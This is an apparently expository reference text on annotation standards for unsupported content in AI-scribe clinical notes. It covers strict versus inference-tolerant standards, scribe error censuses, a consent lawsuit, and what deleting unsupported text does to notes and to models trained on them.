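Doctors also often leave their reasoning unspoken. They may order a scan without saying what it could show, or start a drug without naming the condition it treats. If the scribe's draft supplies the missing reason or diagnosis, an annotator can't tell from the transcript whether the doctor had it in mind. An observer in the room couldn't tell either, because they could see the doctor examine the patient's neck but not what the doctor suspected.

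The main dispute about unsupported content is over treatment reasoning and diagnoses the doctor did not voice. For example, Yim and colleagues' annotators marked the phrase "to evaluate for a possible rotator cuff tear" as unsupported because the doctor had given no reason for the shoulder MRI. A standard that allows inferences might accept it.

### The case for a strict standard

Readers of a signed note assume that the reasons in it are the doctor's own. If the note says a shoulder MRI was ordered for a possible rotator cuff tear, a reader may stop looking once the scan shows no tear. But if a scribe added that reason because shoulder MRIs are often ordered for it, the note doesn't show what the doctor suspected in this patient, which could have been a tumor.

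A strict standard is also easier to apply consistently. Annotators can search a transcript for a stated reason, but they may disagree about what can be inferred from a painful shoulder. When annotators aligned the 66 mock visits described earlier, their F1 scores for tagging text as inferred from the dialogue were no higher than 0.26.

Medical-device regulators make a similar distinction. Australia's Therapeutic Goods Administration (TGA) doesn't class a scribe as a medical device if it only writes up the conversation and adds no clinical content beyond what the health professional said. A scribe that suggests diagnoses, investigations or follow-up the practitioner hadn't identified is a medical device, and the supplier must enter it on a national register unless an exemption applies. In Britain, MHRA's *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026) allows software to suggest clinical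 codes for conditions that somebody named and still count as an administrative tool, provided it doesn't deduce diagnoses from implicit information.

These rules depend on what a manufacturer intends a product to do, so they don't determine how an annotator should count errors. According to the MHRA, hallucinations and other unintended outputs don't in themselves give a product a new purpose. But both regulators distinguish a diagnosis the doctor stated from one the software worked out, even if both are correct.

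AI scribes may often propose diagnoses or treatments beyond those the clinician identified. RACGP's *TGA weighs in on AI discussions*, an article from Australia's college of general practitioners, quotes a review in which users reported that this happened frequently. The evidence is users' reports, not a count of notes.

### The case for allowing inference

A note that only repeated the conversation would be of little use to the next doctor. In *Beyond Literal Summarization*, Vachhani and colleagues treat the note as an interpretation of the visit. They predict that if developers penalize every inference, models will learn to leave out reasoning that clinicians need, producing notes that match the transcript but are incomplete and possibly dangerous. They didn't test this prediction.

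A doctor's actions are also evidence of what the doctor thinks. If a doctor stops a patient's ibuprofen, tests for a bacterium that causes ulcers and prescribes a drug to protect the stomach lining, the doctor fairly clearly considers an ulcer possible. A strict annotator has to ignore that evidence unless the doctor also says "ulcer".

In the census of three commercial scribes, Fox and colleagues found that Scribe A sometimes left out a working diagnosis that the clinician had stated. These omissions produced 53 findings from 22 consultations, or about 32 distinct errors, and the AI graders rated 52 of the 53 findings as critical. In one consultation, the clinician told the patient that the symptoms suggested gastroenteritis. The note contained the resulting advice but no diagnosis, so a reader would not know what the advice was for. A strict standard would have accepted all these diagnoses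 because the clinicians had spoken them, but a plan is just as hard to follow when the note omits a diagnosis because the doctor never named it.

A second group, Fatehi, Ghaffari and colleagues (2026), has built checking software that allows some unsupported claims. *Verification Turns Capability Gaps into Routing Decisions* describes their system at the health company Optum, which compares each draft with its transcript and sends failing drafts back for revision. It sorts unsupported claims into four categories and treats two as ordinary documentation convention: pertinent negatives (relevant symptoms the patient doesn't have) and routine phrasing about which conditions might explain the symptoms. Only the other two lower the note's accuracy score, which has to reach 0.90.

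Suppose a note has 50 claims, of which eight are unsupported and five of those eight are conventional. The note fails with a score of 42/50, or 0.84, if all eight count against it, but passes with 47/50, or 0.94, if only the three that aren't conventional do. The system also rates how serious each unsupported claim is, and a single critical one blocks the note whatever its category.

In the plan section, the system doesn't extract the reasons for future steps as claims, so it might never check a phrase like "to evaluate for a possible rotator cuff tear". This avoids arguments over harmless reasons, but a harmful one could also go unchecked.

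The exemption for pertinent negatives is harder to defend. "Denies chest pain" describes what the patient said, and if nobody asked about chest pain, clinical reasoning cannot supply the answer. The ACI-BENCH annotators marked a line of this type, about ear pain and hearing loss. Fatehi and colleagues tested their system on synthetic conversations with a language model as judge, and acknowledge that they had no clinicians' verdicts for comparison.

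### What the Augnito study measured

Vachhani and colleagues at Augnito tried to show that tolerance also gives more accurate counts. They had a language model write notes from 100 anonymized transcripts in specialties including cardiology, dermatology and family medicine. An LLM judge then split each note into claims and compared them with the facts in the transcript.

The first version of the judge had to flag any claim not directly stated in the conversation. The second version could accept claims in the first three of the study's five tiers, down to reasonable inferences. It first checked for a match to each claim anywhere in the transcript facts. If it found none, it flagged the claim unless the claim was a reasonable inference, a standard summary phrase or a medical term for something the patient had said.

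| Reviewer | Average share flagged |
|---|---|
| Strict judge | 35.2% |
| Inference-tolerant judge | 9.1% |
| Human annotators | 10.4% |

Vachhani and colleagues conclude that the tolerant judge comes close to human judgment and that most of the strict judge's extra flags were mistakes. The averages support the second conclusion much better than the first.

If these rates applied to 1,000 claims, the strict judge would have flagged 352, the tolerant judge 91 and the humans 104. The strict judge would have flagged at least 248 claims that the humans accepted, even if it also caught all 104 of theirs. The tolerant judge's F1 against the humans would be 0.93 if all 91 of its flagged claims were among their 104, about 0.1 if it flagged claims at random, and zero if there was no overlap. The averages would be the same in all three cases, and the study doesn't report the claim-by-claim agreement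 that would show which is closest to the truth.

The human rate is also hard to interpret because Vachhani and colleagues don't say how many people annotated the notes or what instructions they had. In the acknowledgments, the researchers thank one physician, Nikhil Saldanha, for manually verifying the notes. If the annotators were told to accept reasonable inferences, their rate would naturally be close to that of a judge with the same instructions. The researchers describe the remaining gap of 1.3 percentage points as normal variation between annotators, but don't measure that variation.

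The strict judge rejected differences in wording that most advocates of a strict standard would accept. It flagged "nausea without emesis" because the patient had said "vomiting", and lisinopril because he had used the brand name Zestril. The study prints the two judges' verdicts on 15 claims, and they disagree on ten. Five of those ten are paraphrases or alternative drug names, which count as supported under the strict standard defined at the start of this reference. The 35.2% would probably have been a good deal lower if the judge had accepted paraphrases, but the 15 claims aren't a random sample, so they can't show how much lower.

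Besides a new instruction, the second judge had access to a database of medical terms and drug names, and it could check a claim in the plan against facts from the history. Fox and colleagues changed only the instruction, so their experiment is better evidence that the standard alone can change a count. They cite the Augnito result alongside their own but don't regard either standard as the correct one.

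### A stomach-pain visit under both standards

Vachhani and colleagues include one full transcript and its note, so the two standards can be applied to an actual example. The patient is a man who has had burning pain in his upper stomach for three weeks, mostly after meals and at night, and it rises into his chest. He has taken ibuprofen almost daily for six months for his knee. He used to smoke, his father had stomach trouble, and penicillin once gave him a rash.

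The doctor finds that the upper stomach is tender. He wants to test for *H. pylori*, which he describes as a bacterium "that can cause ulcers", and orders blood tests. He stops the ibuprofen, starts a proton pump inhibitor (a drug that reduces stomach acid), gives advice about food and wine, and asks the patient to return in four weeks. He never tells the patient what he thinks is wrong.

The table covers six statements from the note. The verdicts under the tolerant standard come from Augnito's judge where the study reports them. The study doesn't report verdicts for the first two statements or the endoscopy, so those are derived from the judge's written rules.

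| In the note | Closest basis in the transcript | Strict | Inference-tolerant | Who did the reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 54-year-old | None | Unsupported | Unsupported | Nobody |
| 15 pack-year history | He smoked for about 15 years | Unsupported | Unsupported | The software, by assuming an amount |
| Alert, in no acute distress | He answers questions normally | Unsupported | Accepted | Possibly the doctor, by looking |
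| Peptic ulcer disease | The *H. pylori* test and the treatment | Unsupported as a diagnosis | Accepted | Probably the doctor, but less firmly |
| Non-penicillin treatment if the test is positive | The rash from penicillin | Unsupported | Accepted | The software |
| Consider gastroenterology referral and upper endoscopy | The return visit | Unsupported | Referral accepted, endoscopy not | The software |

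Nobody mentions the man's age during the visit. The chart the doctor looks at would have contained it, but the model wrote the note from the transcript. The ACI-BENCH annotators would have left the age in the note because their guidelines made an exception for ages, but it still has no basis in the conversation.

Pack-years are packs smoked per day multiplied by years of smoking. The patient says how long he smoked but not how much, so 15 pack-years is right only if he smoked one pack a day. Half a pack a day would give 7.5 and two packs would give 30. The difference can matter because doctors use this figure to help decide who should have lung-cancer screening. An annotator could easily miss the problem because the transcript mentions both the smoking and the number 15.

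Vachhani and colleagues don't mention either number when they discuss this note. Their two examples of genuine hallucination are a family history of colorectal cancer and an allergy to sulfonamides. Neither appears in the printed note, so they don't show that the tolerant judge catches the real errors in that note.

The judge's rules allow the phrase "no acute distress" if the patient's vital signs are normal, and the study accepts it on that ground. But the transcript contains no vital signs, so this reason has no basis in the conversation. The judge, or whoever wrote the explanation, seems to have inferred normal readings and then used them to justify the phrase. The statement is still likely to be true, because the doctor could see whether the man was in distress, and a patient who chats about his knee probably isn't.

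**Peptic ulcer disease** (PUD) is the best example for accepting diagnoses the doctor did not voice. His words and all his main decisions fit a suspected ulcer, and it would be strange for him not to have one in mind. However, the note lists PUD as a diagnosis, without "possible" or "suspected", when the doctor has told the patient only that some tests are needed. The study's summary of its tiers gives "Likely PUD" as the example of an acceptable inference, but the printed note leaves out "likely".

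The same applies to gastroesophageal reflux disease, which the note also lists. The doctor's advice not to lie down after eating suggests that he had considered reflux, but it does not show that he had diagnosed it.

*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, the companion study to the census, offers a middle position that would catch this. Its review prompt tests whether a clinician would form "a meaningfully different understanding" from the note than the transcript supports. In one worked example, a patient has had chest pain for "maybe a year", the doctor orders a heart tracing and a stress test, and the note records a 12-month history of stable angina. The prompt counts this as an error because the doctor wanted to evaluate the pain and had not diagnosed angina.

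By that test, "peptic ulcer disease" would probably fail and "possible peptic ulcer" would probably pass. "To evaluate for a possible rotator cuff tear" might also pass, since it presents the tear as uncertain. Annotators would still have to judge which differences are meaningful, but they would at least consider how certain the note sounds as well as its topic.

The note presents a non-penicillin treatment for *H. pylori* as the doctor's decision, but he doesn't discuss how he would treat the infection. The standard treatment includes amoxicillin, a type of penicillin, so the software has connected the patient's allergy with a drug that nobody mentioned. Vachhani and colleagues see this as a safety benefit, and a doctor might welcome the reminder. But the doctor might also have asked more about a rash from years ago, or arranged an allergy test, before ruling the drug out.

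The judge accepted "consider GI referral if symptoms persist" because clinical guidelines recommend it. The sentence in the note also mentions upper endoscopy, an examination of the stomach with a camera. The judge's rules require it to flag any procedure that nobody mentioned in the conversation, so it should have flagged the endoscopy, but the printed verdict covers only the referral.

Even if guidelines support a referral, they aren't evidence that this doctor planned one. If the note includes a referral anyway and he decides against it when the pain continues, a later reader may think he forgot his own plan. Under the TGA's rules, a scribe designed to generate follow-up recommendations that the practitioner hadn't identified would have to meet the requirements for medical devices.

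The ulcer and the reason for the shoulder MRI explain decisions the doctor had already made, while the referral adds a decision he had not made. A tolerant standard treats the ulcer and the referral alike, since both are reasonable. An annotator could instead accept inferences that explain the doctor's decisions and reject those that add new ones, and would then have less need to judge whether each new treatment or test is good medicine.

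Canadian Healthcare Technology's *Ontario AG finds flaws in AI scribes* (2026) reports that the fabrications in the Ontario test covered by the Office of the Auditor General of Ontario included treatment steps, such as a referral for therapy or blood tests, that nobody had mentioned in the simulated visits. Physicians objected that the audit took no account of the clinician's review. Henry Li, an emergency physician in Edmonton, also pointed out to JMIR, a publisher of medical journals, that the tests dated from 2024. Current products may do better. The objection about review is weaker for this type of error, because a clinician can easily approve a sensible extra blood test without noticing that it wasn't part of the plan.

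### Plans and options that became completed care

Sometimes the doctor does voice a plan, but the software records it as further along than it was. In 32 of the census's findings, notes recorded planned tests as done, such as the electrocardiogram that nobody had booked yet. In another 14 findings, from four consultations, notes recorded options as prescriptions or orders. In one of these, a clinician offered a choice between two antibiotics, and Scribe C listed both as issued.

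The graders rated 44 of these 46 findings as critical. A nurse who reads that the electrocardiogram has already been done has no reason to book one, and a doctor who later looks for the result won't find it. If the antibiotic list is wrong, another prescriber may think the patient is taking two drugs instead of one.

These are errors under both standards. A reasonable clinician would not conclude that the test had taken place from a plan to look for a free slot. Annotators can still find these errors difficult to mark, because the transcript mentions the test and both drugs. Splitting the note into claims can make this harder. "The doctor prescribed the first antibiotic" and "the doctor prescribed the second antibiotic" each seem to have a source, but neither includes the "or" that connected the two drugs.

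Some cases are also debatable. Suppose a doctor says "I'll start you on a water tablet" and the note reads "started on a water tablet". Many clinicians would accept this as shorthand if the doctor issued the prescription before the patient left, but the transcript may not show whether that happened. Fox and colleagues' reviewers had to reject doubtful candidates, which may be why they upheld a smaller share in this category than in any other. Fox and colleagues think their census understates this category the most.

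Notes can also record urgent instructions as routine ones, as in ten findings from four consultations. In one case, the clinician said sudden weight gain called for urgent contact, but Scribe A's note listed it as a reason to book an ordinary appointment. The symptom and the advice to book an appointment both come from the conversation, but a patient who followed the note could wait too long.

In another consultation, a clinician proposed a thumb spica, a splint that keeps the thumb still, then immediately said, "sorry yeah not a thumb spica we're gonna brace your arm". Scribe A's note says "Thumb spica applied", and Scribe B made a similar error. Fox and colleagues could not place this under any published type of scribe error, because the clinician did mention the splint. An annotator who searched the transcript for "thumb spica" would find it, and would have to read on to see that the patient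 never got one. All 11 findings come from this one consultation and amount to about two distinct errors, so they can't show how often this happens.

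## Statements that the patient understood, agreed or was advised

Many clinical notes end with a stock line such as "All questions were answered" or "The patient understands and agrees with the plan". Yim and colleagues called this category patient acquiescence. Such statements are often hard to check against a transcript, because patients can agree by nodding and can understand without saying so. This is true even though advice and agreement normally happen in conversation, unlike a doctor's suspicion of a torn tendon, which may go unspoken.

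### What the closing lines are for

Informed consent means that a patient agrees to a treatment after learning what it involves, its main risks and the alternatives. Before an operation, the patient usually signs a form. For smaller decisions, such as starting a drug or waiting before having a scan, the note may be the only written evidence that this discussion took place. If a patient later complains that nobody warned her about a side effect, investigators will probably start with the note.

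The stock phrases cover different parts of that conversation. "Risks and benefits were discussed" describes what the doctor told the patient, while "the patient understands" describes what she took in. Agreement is separate from understanding, since a patient can agree to a plan without understanding it, or understand it and still refuse.

Other clinicians also rely on these lines. If the note records a warning not to drive, the next doctor may see no need to repeat it. American physicians can bill separately for some kinds of counseling, such as helping a patient stop smoking, so a false line could support a charge for a service nobody provided.

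A closing line such as "the patient agrees" is useful as evidence only if some notes omit it. Suppose the patient agrees to the plan in 80 of 100 visits. If a template adds the line to all 100 notes, it is correct in 80% of them. If the doctor instead means to write it only when the patient agrees, but includes it in just 60 of those 80 notes and adds it by mistake to one of the other 20, it is correct in 60 of the 61 notes where it appears, or 98%.

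### Easy to add and hard to check

These statements fit almost any visit. They contain no dose, date or body part that could look wrong, and clinicians often end notes with them. A language model or a template could easily add one without any cue from the conversation. The doctor reviewing the draft has little reason to question it, especially after a friendly visit.

A transcript may contain nothing that shows whether the patient understood or agreed. An audio recording doesn't capture a nod, and speech recognition often misses an "mm-hm". If the patient said "okay", the annotator still has to decide what she meant, because the word can mean that she accepts the plan, has heard the doctor, or wants to leave.

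Understanding is even harder to verify, because even the doctor can't observe it directly. The best evidence comes from teach-back, in which the clinician asks the patient to explain the plan in her own words. A transcript that contains her explanation supports "the patient understands" much better than one in which she only says "okay", even repeatedly.

Short answers can also lead to errors elsewhere in a note. In one exchange from Fox and colleagues' census, a clinician speculated about a patient's medication and the patient gave an ambiguous "yes". Two of the scribes recorded this as a confirmed list of current medications. Both AI reviewers rejected the candidate errors, but the clinician from outside the study judged them genuine and graded them critical. All three had the same transcript, so they disagreed about how much a "yes" can support.

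### Four ways to end a visit

The invented shoulder visit can show what different replies support. Suppose the doctor ends by telling the patient that he would like a scan, and that she should stop taking ibuprofen because it upsets her stomach. He says nothing about the risks or benefits of the scan. The visit could then end in any of these ways:

- **Explicit agreement:** She says she will have the scan and stop the ibuprofen. The doctor asks whether she has any questions, and she says no.
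- **A bare "okay":** She says "okay", and they say goodbye.
- **Silence:** The recording contains no reply before the doctor says goodbye.
- **An unanswered question:** She asks what she should take for the pain instead. The doctor's phone rings, and he never returns to her question.

| Line in the note | Explicit agreement | "Okay" | Silence | Unanswered question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advised to stop ibuprofen | Supported | Supported | Supported | Supported |
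| The patient agrees with the plan | Supported | Arguable | Unsupported | Unsupported |
| The patient understands the plan | Supported for what she has to do | Unsupported | Unsupported | Unsupported |
| All questions were answered | Supported in substance, as she had none | Unsupported | Unsupported | Contradicted |
| Risks and benefits of the scan were discussed | Unsupported | Unsupported | Unsupported | Unsupported |

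The statement that the patient was advised about ibuprofen is the easiest to check, because it depends only on what the doctor said. If the doctor gave the advice, the statement is supported even when the patient was looking at her phone.

A patient's explicit agreement doesn't support every statement about what she understood or was told. By repeating the plan, the patient shows that she knows what to do, but not that she knows what the scan might find. Her agreement also doesn't show that the doctor discussed the scan's risks. An annotator who judges the closing lines together would miss these gaps because the visit ended well.

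The "okay" is evidence that she agreed to something, but it came straight after the sentence about ibuprofen, so she may have been accepting only that part. An annotator whose standard allows inference would probably accept "agrees with the plan", while a strict annotator could reasonably object that she never said she would have the scan. Neither has good grounds for accepting "understands". If the note says "The patient understands and agrees", the annotator can mark just the words "understands and".

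Yim and colleagues' annotators seem to have been more lenient when they accepted such a sentence for the man who said "sounds good", because his reply is better evidence that he agreed than that he understood.

A patient's silence doesn't establish that they agreed to a scan. People who object often say so, but some keep quiet and then don't turn up for it. The patient may also have nodded, which only the doctor could confirm.

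In the fourth ending, "All questions were answered" conflicts with the transcript. An annotator could easily miss this because the transcript contains no statement that a question went unanswered. To catch the error, the annotator has to find each of the patient's questions and look for a reply. The missing answer matters because a patient with no other painkiller may well go back to ibuprofen.

### Counseling that never took place

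Software can also record advice that the doctor never gave, such as the advice about substance abuse in Taylor and colleagues' pilot. Fox and colleagues group such errors in their census under "phantom counselling and unasked negative history". Unasked negative history is a record that the patient denied symptoms or conditions that nobody had asked about.

The group contains 20 findings from eight consultations. Eleven are from Scribe B's notes, nine are from Scribe C's, and none are from Scribe A's. Fox and colleagues don't report how many of the 20 concern counseling and how many concern negative history.

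They also don't give the number of distinct errors in this group. There must be at least eight, one for each consultation. If findings repeat as often here as in the whole census, the 20 findings would amount to about nine distinct errors. Fox and colleagues advise against quoting a rate for groups drawn from so few consultations.

In one published example, a clinician asked whether a previous doctor had discussed the risks of aspirin. Scribe C's note recorded that the patient received this advice in the current consultation. An annotator who searched the transcript for "aspirin" and "risks" would find both terms, but in a question about an earlier visit.

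A doctor's question about earlier advice supports only a line such as "Asked whether a previous doctor had discussed the risks of aspirin". If the patient answers yes, the note could add that the patient reports earlier advice. If the patient answers no, the note should make clear that nobody has given the advice yet. Aspirin can cause serious bleeding, and a later doctor who reads that the patient was already warned may not repeat the warning.

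Under the written clinical rubric, 15 of the 20 findings in this group were critical and the other five were less serious. In a separate rating of importance, the reviewing models rated only four as high, 15 as medium and one as low. The aspirin example suggests one reason for the difference, which is that a false record of advice looks minor and causes harm only if someone later relies on it.

The census probably undercounts ordinary closing lines, because its strict instruction exempted normal documentation conventions, and "All questions were answered" is a typical example. Fox and colleagues don't report separate figures for closing lines.

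### The lawsuit against Sharp HealthCare

One disputed statement of this kind has reached court. Jose Saucedo sued Sharp HealthCare in San Diego on 26 November 2025 over its use of an ambient scribe made by Abridge, according to *New Class Action Targets Healthcare AI Recordings* (2025), a summary by the law firm Fisher Phillips. He wants to represent other patients too, and estimates in his complaint that the scribe may have recorded more than 100,000 people.

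In *Lawsuit claims Sharp HealthCare secretly recorded exam room conversations without patient consent*, Heidi de Marco (2025), a health reporter at the San Diego public broadcaster KPBS, reports that Saucedo alleges Sharp recorded patients without telling them, but that their charts contained statements that they "were advised" of the recording and "consented". He says he learned of the recording only when he read the notes from his July appointment. According to the complaint, the clinic apologized and acknowledged that it had recorded him.

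These are one side's allegations. Sharp told reporters it could not comment on pending litigation. The case was still open when EMARKETER's *Health systems hit with lawsuits over AI-recorded visits without consent* covered a later lawsuit, which patients brought against two other Californian health systems in April 2026.

News reports differ on how the consent statements allegedly reached the charts. In de Marco's account of the complaint, Abridge's software inserted them automatically. Health Exec's *Lawsuit claims clinic used AI to record patient conversations without consent* describes the clinic as recording that patients had consented instead of asking them. If the statements were false, they could have come from the language model, a fixed sentence in a template, or a member of staff. An annotator would mark the statements as unsupported in all three cases, but each source would need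 a different fix. Retraining the model, for example, would not change a template that adds the same sentence to every note.

A line in the note about consent to recording matters because the potential damages are large. California generally requires everyone in a confidential conversation to consent before it is recorded. According to ArcaMax, the complaint cites damages of $5,000 per violation under state law. One violation for each of 100,000 patients would therefore come to $500 million. A record of consent would be valuable evidence for the health system if it were true, but would make its position worse if it were false.

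A note may correctly state that the patient consented to recording even though the transcript contains no evidence of it. The clinician has to ask before the recording starts, so the question and answer may both be missing from the transcript. An annotator who compared only the note and the transcript would mark the statement as unsupported. Clinicians can avoid this by asking first, starting the recording and then confirming the patient's agreement aloud. Abridge's website gives clinicians a script for requesting consent, according to EMARKETER, but the script isn't evidence that anyone used it in a particular visit.

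The recording might help settle a dispute, but it may no longer exist. Saucedo says Sharp told him the audio could stay on Abridge's servers for about a month before deletion. If Abridge kept to that schedule, the recording of his July visit may have been deleted before he sued in late November.

Patients may also have no right to hear a recording that still exists. The American Medical Association's *Patients don’t have right to ambient AI recordings, court says* (2026) reports that a Washington judge treated exam-room audio as administrative material, much like a doctor's handwritten notes. The ruling doesn't bind California courts, but if other judges follow it, a patient who disputes a note saying she agreed to something could be unable to obtain the recording, which would be the best evidence.

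Other patients have since sued over ambient scribes. The April 2026 case against Sutter Health and MemorialCare concerns recording without consent, according to TechTarget. In a case against Dayton Children's Hospital in Ohio, a parent says that nobody told the family the scribe was on, according to Van Alstin's *Children's hospital sued for allegedly sharing patient conversations to train AI model* (2026). The hospital strongly disputes the allegations. The reported claims in both cases are about recording and the use of the audio. The Sharp case also includes a claim that the medical record contained a false statement of consent, and Saucedo is asking for his record to be amended, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Patient sues Sharp HealthCare over ambient AI use*.

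Saucedo's complaint also faults Sharp for not using other safeguards. Fisher Phillips lists these as spoken consent at each visit, advance notices, a visible or audible sign that recording is on, and written authorization. A dated form signed by the patient would give an annotator or a court a record, not drafted by the scribe, to check the note against.

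## What deleting unsupported text does to a note

In ACI-BENCH, a program deleted whatever the annotators had marked. This removed the unsupported statements, but sometimes also information a reader would want. Yim and colleagues made exceptions for surnames, units and a few other details because deleting them would have harmed the note's quality or meaning. Readers can check this reasoning by deleting the bracketed words in the paper's short examples and reading what remains.

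### What deletion leaves behind

The annotators marked none of the bracketed words below. The right-hand column shows the text the program would have kept if they had marked them.

| Unsupported words in brackets | After deletion |
|---|---|
| [John Smith] is a [53]-year-old male | is a -year-old male |
| [3 views] of the shoulder | of the shoulder |
| 03/[2022] | 03/ |
| 25 [mg/dl] | 25 |
| MRI [of the head] | MRI |
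| he was seen by Jane [Smith, PA-C] | he was seen by Jane |
| diabetes [type II] | diabetes |

Deletion would break the first three. An editor could repair them without the unsupported details by writing "a male patient", "images of the shoulder" and "March". The other four would still be readable but less useful. For example, a reader would have to guess the unit for "25". "Diabetes" is the weakest case for an exception, because the word alone is a complete and accurate record of what people said.

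The text that the annotators did mark was useful too. With the reason for the shoulder MRI deleted, the radiologist can't tell from the order what to look for, and the next doctor can't tell what question the scan was meant to answer. Doctors follow PSA results over time, and they can't place a result of 0.6 in sequence without its date. The annotators deleted that full date but kept the year in "03/2022", perhaps because "PSA 0.6 ng/mL" still reads well without a date, while deleting the year would have left an awkward "03/".

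Deleting a normal finding can mislead in a different way. Without the line about a well-nourished patient in no distress, a later reader can't tell whether the doctor found nothing wrong, didn't look, or looked and said nothing. The neck examination is reduced to "No carotid bruits appreciable", which reads like a complete result, so a reader might conclude that the doctor listened to the arteries but never felt the neck.

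### No comparison before and after

Yim and colleagues compared the cleaned notes with real family-medicine notes, as described earlier. The cleaned notes averaged 492 tokens (words or pieces of words) and the real ones 683. The researchers did not test whether the deletions made the notes better or worse, which they could have done by showing clinicians the same notes before and after cleaning, or by training the same drafting system on both versions.

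The visits were different, so the gap of 191 tokens doesn't measure what the program deleted. The ACI-BENCH conversations averaged 1,203 tokens, compared with 1,505. The subjective history also accounted for more of the gap than the examination did, although it depends most on speech and should have lost less to the deletions.

Annotators linked 95% of the sentences in the cleaned notes to the transcript, compared with 84% in the real notes. Yim and colleagues attribute the high figure to the deletions. The figure is reasonable evidence that the cleaned notes stay close to the conversations, but it doesn't show whether a clinician could work from those notes.

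### Invented names, sexes and dates

In their census of commercial scribes, Fox and colleagues counted as errors some of the details that ACI-BENCH protects. They recorded 93 findings of invented names and sexes, or about 49 distinct errors, in 34 consultations. One patient gave his name as John Smith, but Scribe C's note described him as "a 32-year-old woman". Several of Scribe A's notes called the patient female from the first line, although nobody had mentioned the patient's sex.

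In another 44 findings, or about 20 distinct errors, a scribe replaced a relative date with an exact one. One patient said the pain "started yesterday", and Scribe C's note dated it to mid-morning on August 9, 2026. The scribes had apparently counted back from the day the researchers ran the recordings. In a real clinic, a scribe would have the date of the visit and could calculate the exact date correctly, so Fox and colleagues consider these dates a weaker example of invention than the names.

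The two approaches to names are compatible if the names come from different sources. ACI-BENCH's files list each fictitious patient's first name, family name and gender, so a developer can give a drafting system that information along with the transcript. The scribes in the census had no patient record, so they were guessing when they added a name that nobody had said.

That explanation doesn't cover ages, which the files don't list, so a system can't learn from the files that the patient is 53. For a model trained only on the transcripts and cleaned notes, surnames and ages in the notes also have no visible source, and the model might learn to invent its own.

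ACI-BENCH's rule about years is the hardest to reconcile with the census. It keeps an unsupported year if somebody mentioned the month. In the census, "last December" became December 2025, which conflicted with the patient's stated age. Fox and colleagues report 21 findings of this kind, all from two consultations.

The reviewing models rated 49 of the 93 identity findings as highly important, but only two of the 44 findings about exact dates. Under the written clinical rubric, which was stricter about dates, 12 of the date findings were critical.

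Deleting the dates would be a poor remedy. The patient said the pain began "yesterday", so removing "August 9, 2026" would also remove when it began. Replacing the date with "the day before the visit" would preserve what the patient said in a form that still makes sense months later.

### Facts that are hard to remove

*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* provides the best evidence of what deletion does to the rest of a note. To test automated checkers, the researchers needed notes with one known fact missing. They corrected notes against the transcripts, then tried to remove single facts from them. Two language models from different companies checked each result.

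The researchers made 126 attempts to remove a fact from every place where a note stated it, and 71 (56%) passed. The other 55 failed, some for more than one reason. In 29, the note still contained the fact, and in 28 it no longer read naturally. In 18, the deletion had also removed another fact, and in 15 it had removed text that didn't state the target fact.

Many of the failures occur because clinical notes repeat facts. Of 1,791 facts that the researchers located in the notes, 574 (32%) appeared in more than one place. Suppose a scribe invents a blood pressure of 128/76 and then writes "blood pressure well controlled" in the plan. If an annotator marks only the reading for deletion, the unsupported conclusion stays in the note, and a reader may assume that the measurement is somewhere in the record.

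The researchers also made 151 partial removals, in which they deleted the main statement of a fact but deliberately left another mention in place. These are closer to what the ACI-BENCH program did, since it deleted one marked span at a time. The checkers passed 114 of the 151. They rejected 29 (19%) at least partly because the note no longer read naturally.

Many deletions needed further editing. Of the 277 removals of both kinds, 104 needed nothing more. In 65, a model fixed grammar or punctuation errors such as "onset Sunday evening.; nausea settling." In another 77, the deletion left a neighboring clause that no longer made sense, and removing those leftovers cut another 340 words in total. For the remaining 31, the cleanup failed a check, so the researchers kept the plain deletion.

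These figures probably overstate the difficulty of deleting unsupported text. The researchers were removing facts that the transcript supported, most of them important enough to appear elsewhere in the note too. But an invented blood pressure may appear only once. Some targets also combined several facts, such as a patient's whole surgical and medical history, which made them almost impossible to remove cleanly. Still, Yim and colleagues don't describe any check for conclusions that the deletions had left without support.

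### What remained in the cleaned notes

Before removing anything, the same researchers used a language model to audit 45 of ACI-BENCH's cleaned notes against the transcripts. It found material discrepancies in every note, 320 in total, or the average of 7.1 per note mentioned earlier. A discrepancy was material if it could change how someone understood or managed the patient's condition.

Facts missing from the note accounted for 185 of the 320, errors for 57, and unsupported statements for only 42, or about one per note. In the other 36, the note turned a doctor's uncertainty into a definite statement. In one note from the wider audit, "i think you've got a little contusion" became a firm diagnosis.

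Including minor discrepancies raises the number of unsupported statements to 193, or 4.3 per note. Some of these may be the surnames, ages and units the annotators left in on purpose, which would help explain why the model rated so few as material. The audit doesn't separate these deliberate exceptions from text the annotators missed, but the researchers published the evidence for each discrepancy, so someone could sort them.

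The audit also covered 53 notes that clinicians wrote for the British primary-care recordings. These notes had no comparable cleaning and contained 154 unsupported statements, or 2.9 per note. ACI-BENCH notes are about three times as long, and for the same amount of text they had about half as many unsupported statements. This is consistent with the cleaning having worked, although the notes also differ in country, format and purpose.

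The audit counted a fact as missing only if it was in the transcript, so correctly deleting unsupported text can't cause a missing fact. But if an annotator overlooked the sentence that supported a finding, the program would have deleted the finding and the audit would have counted it as missing. Without a record of the deletions, nobody outside the project can tell how many of the 185 missing facts were lost this way.

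A single model did the audit under strict instructions, so a clinician might dismiss some of the discrepancies. Even so, the total is high enough that "cleaned" should not be used to mean "correct".

### Training on cleaned text

Deleting unsupported text from training examples may also change what a model writes. Hegselmann and colleagues tested this in 2024 with the hospital-stay summaries described earlier. They removed or replaced the text their annotators had marked in 100 doctor-written summaries. They trained one copy of Meta's Llama 2 on the original summaries and another on the cleaned ones. For OpenAI's GPT-4, they put five original or five cleaned summaries in the prompt as examples.

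The annotators then checked new summaries of 20 other hospital stays without knowing which model had written them. The table gives averages per summary. The first column of numbers includes contradictions, but most of the marks were for unsupported text.

| Model and examples | Marked errors | Missing key facts | Words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 100 original summaries | 2.60 | 3.77 | 98 |
| Llama 2, 100 cleaned summaries | 1.55 | 3.73 | 96 |
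| GPT-4, 5 original summaries | 0.70 | 0.93 | 151 |
| GPT-4, 5 cleaned summaries | 0.40 | 0.97 | 159 |
| GPT-4, no examples | 0.45 | 0.82 | 165 |

After training on the cleaned summaries, Llama 2 made 40% fewer errors without leaving out more key facts. The cleaning mostly reduced larger inventions. Unsupported medical conditions fell from 16 to 7 across the 20 summaries, while small unsupported additions such as "mild" fell only from 11 to 10. Contradictions rose from 3 to 4.

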